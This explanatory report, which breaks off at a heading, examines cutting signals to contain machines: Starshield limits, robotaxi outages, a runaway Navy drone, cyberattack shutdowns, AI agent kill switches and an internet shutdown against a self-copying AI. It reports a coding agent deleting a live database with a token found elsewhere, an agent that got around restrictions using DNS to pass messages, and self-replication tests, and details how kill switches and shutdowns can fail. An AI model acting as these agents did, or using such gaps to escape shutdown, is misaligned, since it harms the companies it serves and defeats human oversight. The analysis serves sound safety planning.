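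Higher speeds returned on 24 October, but in November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the limit was back along the front and over occupied territory. The limit also hampered defence. Ukraine's interceptor drones use Starshield to chase jet-powered Shaheds, which fly at 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, according to Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy accuses SpaceX of restricting Starshield terminal speeds*. Zelensky blamed the limit for many successful strikes on electricity substations. In mid-November, two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that the limit was still in force (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

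Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit, so although Ukraine can measure it every day by flying drones, it cannot tell whom to persuade to change it. SpaceX denied any change. Elon Musk, who controls the company, said that the US government decides how Ukraine may use Starshield. In October, however, he had accused Ukraine of breaking the rules by using civilian Starlink for attacks and said that he had closed this "loophole". US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had given no order. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told Zelensky that Starshield was more under the government's control than SpaceX's.

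Kuragina thinks that an independent satellite network would take Ukraine years to build, and that the most realistic alternative is to combine several communication channels with more autonomous drones. A drone that can find and attack a target by itself would no longer depend on SpaceX or Washington, but its own commanders would also find it harder to call back.

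## Driverless cars and drones that lose a signal

When a machine loses a signal, it follows its fallback behaviour for the minutes it takes someone to reach it or restore the signal, so cutting the signal contains the machine only as well as the fallback does. Driverless cars provide the clearest evidence, because AI drives them and they have lost signals on public streets in front of many witnesses.

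### Stop, hold, return or continue

Builders mostly choose among four fallbacks, each of which needs something to be still working.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it is safe | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or land | Brakes, or clear ground below | A car park, an empty field | A junction, a motorway lane, a crowd |
| Hold position or circle | Fuel or battery, and a way to sense drift | Empty airspace | A flight path, or any wait that outlasts the battery |
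| Return to base | A known position, a clear route and a way to land | A test range | A battlefield, where the flight home can lead the enemy to the pilot |
| Continue | Instruments good enough to finish alone | An airliner that loses its radio | An armed drone whose target has changed |

Aviation rules require airline pilots who lose their radio in cloud to keep to their cleared route, so that controllers can predict where the aircraft will be and move others out of its way. Driverless cars usually stop instead, aiming for what the standards body SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not cover whether the stopped car is blocking a fire engine.

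Pulling out of traffic before stopping is often better than stopping in a lane, but it can also cause serious harm. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, for which the fallback was to pull over, so the car moved again and dragged her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would remain stopped after such a collision. The car hadn't lost a signal, but the case shows that a sensible fallback can be dangerous when the software misjudges the situation.

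### A traffic cone on the bonnet

In July 2023 a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel spread the word that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a driverless car. Its members put cones on cars belonging to Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo. They complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and hoped to influence a state regulator that was about to decide whether both companies could expand.

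The cone blocked only part of the view of the car's cameras and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance). The map, satellite positioning, mobile link and motors still worked. But the software apparently treated the cone as an obstacle the car could not get clear of, so the car stood still with its hazard lights flashing until somebody removed the cone.

The cone was a very effective way to contain the car. A cone costs about as much as a taxi ride, it worked at once, and anyone could remove it. It worked because the builders had designed the car to stop as a fallback. If they had designed it to keep going, the activists would have caused a car to drive on the road with impaired sensors.

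The protest also caused the harm the protesters were complaining about, since a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it. Cruise made this point, and Waymo called the protest vandalism. The activists posted videos but no tally, so it is unclear how many cars they stopped. Neither company seems to have changed how its cars behave in response, and it is hard to see what they should have changed.

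The regulator approved the expansion on 10 August. The next evening, up to ten Cruise cars stalled in the city's North Beach district. Cruise said that a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its staff's contact with the cars.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo cars were on the road. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800.

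The cars' own cameras, lidar and radar still worked during the outage, and Waymo had prepared for traffic lights that go dark. Its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. But the software sometimes also sends a request to a person in a remote office to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies.

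Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted the mobile networks that carry the requests. Some cars may therefore have been unable to send one, though nobody has published how many.

A queue for remote help can explain most of what happened, even if every request got through. Asking for help is a cautious fallback for one car, but it can paralyse a fleet when every car needs it on the same afternoon. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian report, Waymo relies on about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines, who offer suggestions to the software but do not steer. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that all 70 are serving 800 cars in San Francisco and that each request takes an assistant one minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 assistants are busy at any moment. If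 each car needs help after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can keep only 350 cars moving, and the other 450 stand still for more than six minutes at a time.

GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, summarises an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company* based on hundreds of pages of city records. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. A fire crew on its way to the burning substation lost several minutes moving another car.

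Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone, on a day when 911 calls rose by 40%. Some of the cars froze mid-ride with passengers inside, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025).

Waymo stresses that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or roughly four crossings for every long stop. The two figures don't conflict, because a car that waited five minutes before crossing still got through. One long wait in every four or five junctions might be tolerable for a driver, but it isn't for an ambulance behind several of these cars.

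Waymo eventually had its cars pull over, park, and return to their depots in waves. The company says it did this while officials were urging people to stay off the streets. According to GSMinfo, Mayor Daniel Lurie at first could not reach Waymo, and when he got through to its co-chief executive, he demanded that it stop the service.

Parking a whole fleet is a much better fallback than having each car stop wherever it is, but a car that has lost its mobile link can't receive the order to park. An authority that cut mobile data to contain a fleet of misbehaving cars would probably cause gridlock like San Francisco's, and should count blocked ambulances among the harms of the cut.

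### What changed after the power cut

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and to train more police and firefighters in handling its cars. By March 2026 it had trained over 30,000, up from 25,000 in December. It also said it could call in extra staff during a crisis but, according to Blasting News, did not say how many.

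The software update makes cars somewhat more likely to keep driving instead of stopping as a fallback. This should make gridlock rarer, at some risk that a car enters a dark junction when it shouldn't. The human check was already an imperfect protection against such mistakes. US accident investigators reported that a remote assistant told a Waymo to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

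Blasting News counts at least six recent emergencies in which police or firefighters had to move a stopped driverless car. In August 2025 a Waymo near a roadside fire in Redwood City could not get past the slowed traffic even with remote help, and a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

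Waymos blocked the city's streets again on 4 July 2026, though this time they had not lost a signal. Dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio after the fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some idled until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours until tow trucks came. A stopped electric robotaxi still uses its battery to run its computers and sensors, so stopping works as a fallback only for a limited time.

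San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. If the city sets a boundary before the cars arrive, it contains them without stopping them in traffic. Lurie also supports state and national standards for how driverless cars behave in an emergency.

### The helicopter that flew towards Washington

A fallback is also software and can fail like any other software. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, at Patuxent River in Maryland. It was flying a programmed route on autopilot, so the test is evidence about fallbacks rather than AI.

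Operators lost contact with the helicopter drone about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal. A program should then have brought it straight back to the airfield to land, but this "did not happen as planned", according to a Navy officer quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, the drone flew about 23 miles north-northwest at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

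Press reports disagree about what the helicopter was programmed to do when it lost its signal. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that it was programmed to circle, while Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it was programmed to land. The officer's version is the most reliable. The Navy blamed a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action contributed.

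The operators regained control by switching to a different ground control station, which took about 30 minutes according to IEEE Spectrum. The military had nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. It came within about 40 miles of Washington, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Having flown 23 miles in half an hour, it could have covered that distance in under an hour. It met no other aircraft, and the Navy restricted Fire Scout flights while it dealt with the fault. The helicopter was contained by restoring its signal. Anyone who had cut the link on purpose, trusting the return program, would have had no way to command the runaway helicopter.

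Breaking Defense (2011) reported that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had found that the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, failed to complete more than half of its missions from a Navy warship, largely because of problems with the communications link. The officers in charge of the programme rejected much of that review. But if the tester was even roughly right, the helicopter's fallback for a lost link was part of its ordinary operation and needed testing as thoroughly as its engine.

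A drone can also return and then fail to land. In March 2012 a Fire Scout unmanned helicopter came back to the frigate USS Simpson from a surveillance mission but couldn't lock on to the system that guides it down to the deck. After several approaches and a long effort to fix the problem, the operators moved the helicopter a safe distance from the ship and ditched it in the sea, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. They still had a command link, so they could choose where it went down. The US Air Force had less choice in September 2009, when it had to bring down one of its own armed Reaper drones that had stopped responding over Afghanistan.

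### What an American weapon may do when communications fail

For an armed machine, the fallback must also specify whether the machine may keep choosing targets alone. The 2012 version of the US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, addressed this for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. Such weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

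The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that sentence. It requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

With the link down, the weapon can't get any input, so it has to break off. But losing the link does not in itself trigger this requirement. If the department has approved a weapon to choose its own targets, it may keep doing so out of contact as long as it stays within its limits. The directive also doesn't specify what the weapon should do after breaking off, such as return, land or destroy itself.

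The 2012 prohibition still applies indirectly to semi-autonomous weapons. A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked may still finish the attack after the link fails. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when an enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, so it needs approval from three senior officials before development and from three before it enters service, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for defending bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

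So the change is smaller than the missing sentence suggests, though an engineer now has to infer a rule that used to be explicit. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also finds the two versions similar in substance. She stresses that the directive only determines which weapons need extra review and does not prohibit or authorise any particular kind.

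Human Rights Watch (2023) is more critical of the revision, partly for removing a reference to unauthorised parties taking control of a weapon. But it welcomed the new limit on area, which is especially important for a weapon that nobody can contact. That limit works only if the weapon can locate itself accurately. If jamming has made its estimated position drift by 2 kilometres, it can be outside its permitted area without detecting the error. The time limit is more reliable because it requires only a clock.

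Armies have a strong reason to have drones continue their missions when they lose a signal. War on the Rocks notes that American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important to them. If a drone flew home whenever its link failed, the enemy could turn it back by jamming the link. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, but it allows for continuing by stating that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

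The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Pentagon was still revising the directive in late September, after the deadline, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on *The Washington Post*.

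No international rule covers this. At talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia got negotiators to drop a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. In November the countries involved gave themselves two more years to propose rules, which may end up optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

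The same article reports that on many drones in Ukraine, AI takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour that takes 18 seconds, during which cutting the pilot's link makes no difference. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous if a person had picked the target. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes a Russian drone that struck in July 2026 after its AI had chosen the target. It carried no equipment for remote piloting, so defenders had no link to jam and its own side had no link to call it back with. After launch, the only limits on it were those its builders had put into the software.

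## What disconnecting costs a company

In 2025 three large British companies took their computer systems offline to stop hackers: the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), and the Co-op, a member-owned group best known for its food shops. The intruders were people, so these cases show what disconnecting costs a company but not whether it would contain an AI system. The cost matters for AI because companies now give work to AI agents that they may have to disconnect quickly.

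### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on JLR began in late August 2025. Early on Monday 1 September, staff at the Halewood plant near Liverpool received an email telling them not to come to work, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover 'severely disrupted' by cybersecurity incident*. The next day the company said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had responded by "proactively shutting down our systems". Its three British plants, which normally build about 1,000 cars a day, made nothing for five weeks. Dealers' systems failed intermittently, and some customers cancelled their orders.

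On 25 September, before restarting its plants, JLR reported that it could again process enough invoices to start clearing its unpaid bills to suppliers, and that its parts warehouse was returning to full operation. Four days later it expected some manufacturing to resume within days. Paying suppliers first was probably wise, since a carmaker cannot restart if the firms that make its parts have gone bankrupt.

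The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit body that ranks cyber incidents by their cost, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Digital Watch's *CMC pegs JLR hack at £1.9bn with 5,000 firms affected* reports that the CMC worked from public data, surveys and interviews. Most of the loss was manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers, as Pearson reported for Reuters, and the total assumes that JLR would be back to full production by January 2026.

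The CMC did not separate the cost of the attack from the cost of disconnecting, and it would have struggled to. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* notes that JLR never explained publicly what kind of attack it was, so the analysts had to guess. If the hackers had already wrecked the systems that run the factories, the plants would have stopped anyway and disconnecting added little to the loss. If JLR disconnected before they did any damage, disconnecting caused nearly the whole loss. The £1.9 billion is therefore best read as an upper limit on the cost of disconnecting.

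### The Co-op and Marks & Spencer

Hackers got into the Co-op's network on Friday 25 April 2025 by impersonating an employee and answering enough security questions to get that person's account reset. They began misusing the account about an hour later, and the company's defences flagged it within minutes. Rob Elsey, who runs the Co-op's technology, told MPs on the Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that his staff spent the next day locking accounts and restricted remote access on the Sunday.

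That did not end the intrusion. The following Thursday, they found software inside the network trying to contact the attackers' website, which is usually how ransomware (a program that scrambles a victim's files so criminals can demand payment) gets delivered. The defences were blocking the hostile addresses they recognised, but staff were watching about 4,000 contacts a minute, and a single unlisted address could have let the ransomware in. So they cut all communication in that part of the network for about a week while they rebuilt some 40 key machines. Service returned after about two weeks.

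The block stopped the systems that order food from suppliers and send it to shops, so depots went back to manual procedures and some shelves emptied. Funeral staff worked on paper. The legal services business was disrupted more than most because its staff logged in through the route that Elsey's team had closed, and it stopped taking new clients. All the shops stayed open, and online sales and card payments kept working. Independent co-operative societies that buy through the group also received fewer goods. The Co-op had to give priority to shops in places such as the Scottish islands, where customers have nowhere else to buy food.

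M&S was slower to notice its intruders. They got in on 17 April, also by impersonation, and the company found them late on 19 April, the Saturday of Easter weekend. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that M&S shut systems down as a defence and then found it very difficult to bring them back safely. At first, everyone working on the recovery had to be inside a protected data centre. The shops stayed open, but M&S took no online orders for about six weeks, until 10 June, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In July, Norman expected M&S to still be restoring background systems in October or November.

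The published losses measure different things:

| Company | Estimate | What it counts | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLR | £1.9 billion | Losses across the British economy, without any ransom | CMC |
| Co-op | £206 million | Lost revenue in the first half of 2025 | Co-op |
| Co-op | £120 million | Lost profit over the full year, allowing for limited insurance | Co-op |
| M&S | £300 million | Lost profit, before insurance and savings | M&S |
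| M&S and Co-op | £270–440 million | Lost sales, including those of suppliers and franchisees, plus recovery and legal costs | CMC |

Retail Systems reported the CMC's joint figure in *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. Retail Insight Network quoted the Co-op's finance chief giving the company's full-year forecast.

Norman said that each week without online sales cost M&S roughly £10 million in profit. Six weeks at that rate come to £60 million, a fifth of the company's estimate of the total damage. The rest presumably came from the manual work, the disrupted supply of goods and the months of partial recovery. Restarting may cost a company far more than the hours it spends disconnected.

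The Co-op lost much less money than M&S, but more relative to its profits. S&P Global (2025) calculates that M&S's £300 million loss was about a third of its annual operating profit. The attack cost the Co-op an estimated £60 million in profit in the first half alone, compared with a pre-tax profit of £58 million in the same months of 2024, according to Northern Financial Review's *Co-op cyber attack takes £206m revenue bite* (2025).

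### Whether the Co-op's early cut limited the damage

In the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, the hackers complained that the Co-op had never suffered ransomware because it took itself offline, "tanking sales, burning logistics, and torching shareholder value". Their admission that the attack failed is fairly credible, since it embarrasses them and agrees with the Co-op's account. Their claim that the Co-op did the damage to itself is more self-serving, because a criminal gang would like its next victim to hesitate before disconnecting. Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, thought the company had made a good call in accepting a short disruption to avoid a longer one imposed by criminals.

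The comparison with M&S is weaker evidence than it looks, because M&S disconnected too, although Norman thought the Co-op had probably disconnected more radically. M&S also took two days to find its intruders, while the Co-op took about an hour, although the hackers boasted to the BBC that they had been in the Co-op's network for "a while".

The two companies' networks also differed. The Co-op had divided its network into zones, so it could close one and keep selling. M&S had a mixture of old and new systems that were harder to separate, though it told MPs that more than half of them were unaffected at the height of the attack. M&S also relied more on its online shop, which makes a third of its clothing and home sales. Card data reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* show that daily spending fell 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed,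 and 11% at the Co-op in the first 30 days. Some of that gap would have appeared even if both companies had reacted equally fast.

JLR's case suggests that a company's losses do not depend only on how fast it acts. JLR also says it acted immediately, yet it lost five weeks of production. A shop can sell what is on the shelves while staff order by telephone, but a car plant has no equivalent.

The Co-op's cut very probably stopped the ransomware, and the company's divided network probably made the cut affordable. But by then the hackers had already copied the personal data of 6.5 million members. M&S's £300 million is a crude guide to what ransomware would have cost the Co-op. By that figure and the rule for weighing a cut, losing £120 million was worthwhile if the cut lowered the chance of that outcome by at least 40 percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because the Co-op would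 have lost part of the £120 million anyway.

### What an agent kill switch cuts

A company's AI agent is usually a program that sends requests to a language model and carries out the replies with the company's tools, such as its databases, email and code. Most tools require a credential, such as a token, a string of characters that shows who is asking and what they may do. An operator can therefore stop an agent by cutting its link to the model, revoking its credentials, shutting down the program or disconnecting it from the network.

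Several companies began selling "kill switches" for AI agents in 2026. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that revokes one agent's access and leaves the others running. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that the security company CrowdStrike announced one in November that stops the agent, keeps it from restarting on the same machines and bars it from the company's network, but a human administrator has to trigger it.

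MuleSoft's main selling point is precision. The company says that on most platforms an operator can only tear down the whole environment in which a faulty agent runs, which also takes healthy agents offline. Operators hesitate to do that on suspicion alone, but they can act early if a false alarm means a few seconds of downtime instead of a weekend. MuleSoft has a product to sell, but its argument is sound, and the Co-op followed the same logic when it closed one zone instead of everything.

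Revoking an AI agent's credential leaves other users unaffected, but it works only on systems that check the credential, and only for credentials the operator knows about. An agent that has found someone else's password can go on using it. Unplugging the network blocks the use of every password over it, known or not, but also stops all legitimate work on that network and often the monitoring.

Revoking an agent's access can also take longer than the term "kill switch" suggests. Okta, which manages logins for companies, says an administrator has to disable three records by hand. It also says that tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, unless someone revokes them too. If tokens last an hour and the agent got a new one a minute before the order to cut it off, that token will work for another 59 minutes unless it is revoked.

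Buyers should also check which link a product cuts. In a post announcing its switch, MuleSoft promised that killing an agent would instantly revoke its tokens and block its credentials. MuleSoft's technical instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a narrower switch that blocks a registered agent from the model proxy, the relay through which it reaches its language model, and only at proxies where the customer has installed the policy. An agent without its model can't decide on a next step, but a program it has already started to copy files may keep copying.

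None of these products solves the problem of noticing in time. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that a kill switch is a brake, and that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and used it to delete the volume with one command. The volume held the real database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

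PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and that the company worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Crane believed the command had destroyed the newer backups. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that they only appeared to be gone and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

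No human could have cut the agent off in time. Even OpenAI's Control Room allows up to 35 seconds after somebody gives the order, and here nobody had seen any reason to give one. Once Railway had accepted the command, stopping the agent would not have cancelled it.

Revoking the agent's credentials beforehand might not have helped either, because PocketOS had not issued the token to the agent. A switch that cut the agent off from its model would have worked, but only if something had raised the alarm before the agent sent the deletion command. An automatic filter on outgoing commands could have held back any that delete data, but it would have had to judge them by their content, since the token was valid.

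Michael Vallas, whose company Goldilock Secure sells equipment for disconnecting networks, draws a different lesson from PocketOS. He proposes an "air gap on demand", in which a software alert triggers an immediate physical disconnection of the databases and backups. This is faster than relying on a person, but it has the same weakness, since the alert must come before the command. It seems better suited to backups, which can stay disconnected most of the time with little disruption. Vallas describes a company's main business as the one thing it never wants to turn off, unless waiting would do more damage than disconnecting.

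Railway's own fix was less dramatic and probably more effective. Its website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway now applies the delay to both, so an operator in Crane's position would have two days to notice the mistake instead of nine seconds. The token also gave access to the whole account, although Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating the token did not make this choice obvious.

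Kill switches are more useful against harm that builds up over time. An agent stuck in a loop may run up a bill all afternoon, and one that leaks customer records may send them out a few at a time, so stopping either after ten minutes prevents most of the loss. Even at PocketOS, a switch might have prevented a second mistake because, as Abdelwahab points out, an agent that has done damage tends to keep going while it tries to repair the damage.

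### How the loss grows as agents do more of the work

M&S got through its crisis partly because it still had people who could do the work. Norman told MPs that shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years, and that he was old enough to remember the clipboards. A company that has given the work to agents may have too few staff to do it by hand, and nobody who remembers how.

The loss then grows much faster than the agents' share of the work. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 orders an hour, earns £10 on each, and has to cut off all its agents. Its staff can take on 10% more than their usual load in an emergency.

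| Orders an hour handled by agents | Extra orders staff can take on | Orders lost per hour | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | £100 |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | £4,500 |
| 900 | 10 | 890 | £8,900 |

The agents' share rises ninefold from the top row to the bottom, but the loss rises 89-fold, because a firm that moves more orders to agents also keeps fewer people who could take them back. The firm in the bottom row has the strongest reason to leave a suspicious agent running, even though its agents can do the most harm.

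A precise switch reduces this loss only if the agents are independent. If one agent checks stock, the next places orders and a third pays suppliers, stopping the first leaves the other two idle or, worse, working from old figures. If all the agents use the same language model, cutting the link to it stops them all.

### What makes a cut cheaper

Dividing the network helped the Co-op most. Elsey said that its payment systems are air-gapped and its online services fenced off, so neither had to stop. Companies can similarly isolate AI agents by giving each its own credentials, limited to its task, and by keeping test systems away from real data. Norman said that retailers cannot afford to duplicate their systems as fully as banks, which have multiple backups and perhaps three times the computing capacity they need.

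Manual procedures help only if somebody has tried them recently. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other companies to make sure they can run on pen and paper. The Co-op had paper systems ready, but its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, told MPs that the important question was how often a company tests them. He thought the most useful preparation had been deciding in advance who would make decisions and how, since nobody can predict which system will fail. The Co-op's board had rehearsed this kind of attack. A firm that relies on agents could run a similar test by switching them off for a morning every few months to see which work stops.

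Insurance spreads the loss but does not reduce the total. M&S had doubled its cover the year before the attack and expected a substantial payment. The Co-op had cover for its immediate response but did not expect to claim for its later losses.

Restarting needs practice too, since it took up most of the time in all three cases. Norman said that it isn't like changing a fuse and turning the lights back on, as people imagine. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for its customers, warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified" and takes them through a trial run. MuleSoft recommends stopping and restoring a test agent before doing the same to a real one.

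Its restore command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, which is what an operator wants after a false alarm. But if someone had manipulated the agent with hidden instructions, restoring it may bring those instructions back. The operator therefore also has to practise starting a clean agent and deciding which of the old agent's unfinished jobs to complete, repeat or undo.

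## Shutting down the internet to stop an AI that has spread

If an AI model had copied itself onto computers in many countries, a government trying to stop it would not know which machines it was running on, as a company usually does with its own AI agents. Switching off one copy would leave the others running, some probably on machines whose owners had noticed nothing. Axios concludes that there is "no single plug to pull" because commercial AI already runs on many servers at once. The government could still try to cut the network that connects the copies, which for a model spread worldwide means the internet.

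### How a model could spread

To copy itself, a model has to move its weights to another machine powerful enough to run them, and then start the program there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports a test in which a model spread across computers in four countries, though researchers had deliberately left those computers easy to break into. OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves in this way during the Hugging Face breach.

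An AI may not need to break into computers to spread. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, suggests that an AI could contact a cloud computing provider and find a way to run there, according to Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, draws a weaker conclusion from the recent incidents, saying the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured sandboxes.

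A model's size determines where copies of it could run. The largest models need servers with many specialised chips, most of which are in data centres, while small ones run on a good home computer. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres, but do not know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. Even in data centres, finding the copies could take time. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

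### Three ways to shut down the internet

Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, asked in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* whether the United States could shut down the global internet quickly and without lengthy negotiations. He considered this only for an AI about to cause a catastrophe, because the shutdown itself would do so much harm. He also considered detonating nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics rather than disconnect them, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike.

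One way to shut down the internet would be to disrupt its routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. A few very large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, carry traffic between other networks. If all of these providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, although every cable would still work.

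The United States would have to control almost all the Tier 1 providers at once, and most of them are probably based abroad, though nobody publishes an official list. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. Vermeer also doubts that the shutdown would contain an advanced AI, because it might set up its own routes through smaller networks. If Washington could compel only the American providers, it might isolate the United States from the rest of the world, which is much less than shutting down the whole internet.

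The domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, seems easier to attack. It relies on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day after the root servers were shut down.

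After that, people could not find most websites, but a program can store the numerical addresses it needs and skip the name system, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem". The agent that got around OpenAI's restrictions in September 2026 relied on the name system to carry its messages, but a model with copies in many countries would probably have other channels.

The remaining method is to disconnect cables. Networks meet at internet exchange points, buildings where companies plug into one another's equipment. There are more than 1,000 exchanges. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and over 600 are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic.

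Shutting down the internet would still leave some connections through satellites, domestic lines and private links between large companies. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect equipment, and nearly every government would have to agree. Vermeer considers this infeasible unless countries first rebuild the internet so that they can disconnect it quickly.

His case against a complete shutdown is convincing, because engineers built the internet to survive the loss of its parts. Whether his doubts about routing and names are justified depends more on how capable the AI is. A model of ordinary ability might well fail to work around a directory that had stopped working. But such a model would also be easier to stop by other means, so a government would have less reason to shut down the internet.

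### What a partial cut would slow

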